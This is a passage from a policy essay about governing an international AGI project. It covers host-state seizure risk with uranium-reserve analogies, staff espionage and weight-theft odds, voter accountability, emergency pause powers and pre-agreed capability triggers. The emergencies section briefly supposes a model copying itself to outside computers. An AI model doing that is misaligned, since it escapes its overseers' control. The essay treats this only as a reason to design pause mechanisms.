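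Kazakhstan had little to gain by breaking its word. Donors gave about $150 million for the whole reserve, while Kazakhstan mines roughly 40 percent of the world's uranium and earns billions of dollars a year from it. Seizing the stock would have frightened its customers and gained it only fuel that anyone could buy on the market. The material was also unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment, and Kazakhstan had no enrichment plant. In terms of the seizure condition, sole control had very little value compared with continued cooperation.

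Replaceability only partly explains Kazakhstan's restraint. In 1994 the same plant had about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium left over from the Soviet Union, enough for some two dozen bombs. Kazakhstan told the United States about it and let American aircraft take it away in return for compensation. It was also giving up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Its leaders evidently preferred foreign investment and good relations with the great powers to a nuclear arsenal that would have been costly and dangerous to keep.

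Russia, which has far more nuclear power, accepted looser terms for a similar reserve. In 2010 it set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for the IAEA at Angarsk in Siberia, but the agency takes ownership only when it orders fuel for a customer. Small states hosting an AGI project might likewise accept foreign ownership on their soil, while the strongest host might promise only to deliver on request.

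### Spies and thieves

Bostrom asks how anyone could stop the staff of a "CERN for AGI" from stealing code or a model before it was safe to release, if they came from all over the world and had diplomatic protection. Any host's security service would share this objection. CERN can accept this risk because it publishes its physics.

Whether a host state would agree depends on how much immunity staff receive. In May 1978, in New Jersey, the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat for buying secrets about submarine warfare. They had immunity only for their official work, a judge ruled that spying was not part of it, and a jury convicted them. A third man, an attaché at the Soviet mission, had full diplomatic immunity and went home. An AGI project could give most of its staff the same limited immunity as the UN employees, so that the host could still prosecute spies. But the few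 dozen people who most need full diplomatic immunity to protect them from a hostile host could also do the most damage as spies.

The members could vet recruits jointly, let any founder reject a candidate, and require each government to prosecute its own citizens if they betray the project. They could also limit recruitment at first. MacAskill chose the five English-speaking founders partly because they already share secrets.

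More sites also give thieves more opportunities. Suppose each site with a complete, readable copy of the weights has a 3 percent chance of losing it to spies each year. With nine such sites and independent risks, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.97<sup>9</sup>, or about 24 percent. If only three sites run the model and the others keep encrypted copies, the chance falls to about 9 percent. But then only three hosts have working models, and if those are seized, the other members could be left with files they have no chips to run.

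How much to worry about theft depends on what one fears. If China stole the model from a Canadian site, a second great power would have it, which is bad for anyone who wants a single careful developer with time to slow down. It might be less bad for someone who mainly fears that one government will dominate the world, because a stolen copy would break that government's monopoly. MacAskill wants to prevent both the spread of the model and domination by one government, so he has to accept some risk of each.

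### Who answers to voters

If no government can seize a project, voters may be unable to control it either. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), a September 2026 reply to Amodei's first essay on slowing AI, raised a similar concern. It questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Legal immunity would make the lack of outside control worse if it protected a company's managers and nobody outside the company could remove them.

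Bostrom replies that national control is less democratic than it looks. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's people, so an American government project would exclude the other 95.8 percent even if every citizen had an equal say. He compares this with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If 4.2 percent of people share control equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, which is slightly less unequal.

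That comparison works better for profits than for power. An American without savings can vote for Congress but has no vote in a corporation, and a poor farmer in Kenya has no say in either. Bostrom's doubt that a national project would stay under democratic control is better supported. Only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

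In an intergovernmental project, voters could replace the ministers who instruct their country's delegate. But if the eight smaller founders divided their 15 percent of the votes equally, each would have less than 2 percent, so Canadians who elected a new government would have little effect on the project. Publishing the votes and the safety reports would help somewhat, as would leaving governments the power to prevent harm but not to take control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warns against overly broad regulatory power.

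### Emergencies

Safeguards that need many signatures can be too slow in a crisis. Bostrom compares fast AGI development to a military campaign, where commanders have to use their own judgment because nobody can write regulations quickly enough. If a model began copying itself to outside computers, waiting for six governments to vote could be disastrous.

Stopping the model need not require a vote, though. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that both technical staff and leaders of an American government project should be able to trigger an emergency pause, while a board with authority from Congress approves new training. An international project could similarly let any site director halt the machines at once and require the members' consent to restart them. Governments can also learn of an emergency quickly if they prepare for it. The paper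 describes an American alert system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

An emergency that requires using the model is more difficult. A member under cyberattack from another advanced AI might need the project's best model within the hour. Intelsat's rule of relaxing the voting requirement after 60 days would be too slow, and relaxing it after 60 minutes would let a host invent an attack and wait for the requirement to drop. The members could approve a few defensive uses in advance, on machines that several of them monitor, with permission that lapses after a day. The host would get help without getting the weights, though it could still abuse the model during that day.

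### Agreeing before the value is clear

A host state gives up less, or thinks it does, if it agrees to limits before anyone knows what the technology will be worth. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, with American support and no votes against. Mining them was still a distant prospect. By 1982 negotiators had turned the principle into a treaty with an international mining authority, but companies had invested in exploration and President Reagan refused to sign. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters without going through that authority. The principle was easy to support early on, but it did little to restrain the United States once the minerals mattered.

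MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect AI to improve itself at enormous speed, because they may then accept larger sacrifices and other countries' threats become more believable. If they expect AI to be about as important as electricity, he thinks they will care mostly about sharing costs. But a leader who expects AGI to bring a lasting monopoly also has the strongest reason to refuse partners, though the same belief would make allies push harder.

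MacAskill's draft treaty would be an interim arrangement, as the Intelsat agreement was, and the members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Waiting to settle permanent terms helped Intelsat's smaller members because the American lead shrank in the meantime. After AGI the lead might grow, and the country with the most chips could then demand better terms than it had at the start. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to increase. The allies would do better to settle the rules on keys, sites and voting in the first treaty and leave matters such as profit shares for later.

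The members could also agree now on limits that take effect only when a model passes a certain test, such as doing most of a laboratory's research without help. A host that doubted such a model was coming would then expect to give up little by signing. A host that ran the test alone could report a falsely low score. Evaluators from several member countries could run it instead, with the kind of access that Anthropic has begun to give outsiders. The locks and split keys would have to be in place before the test, because a host that had just learned it had a decisive model would have little reason to let anyone install them.
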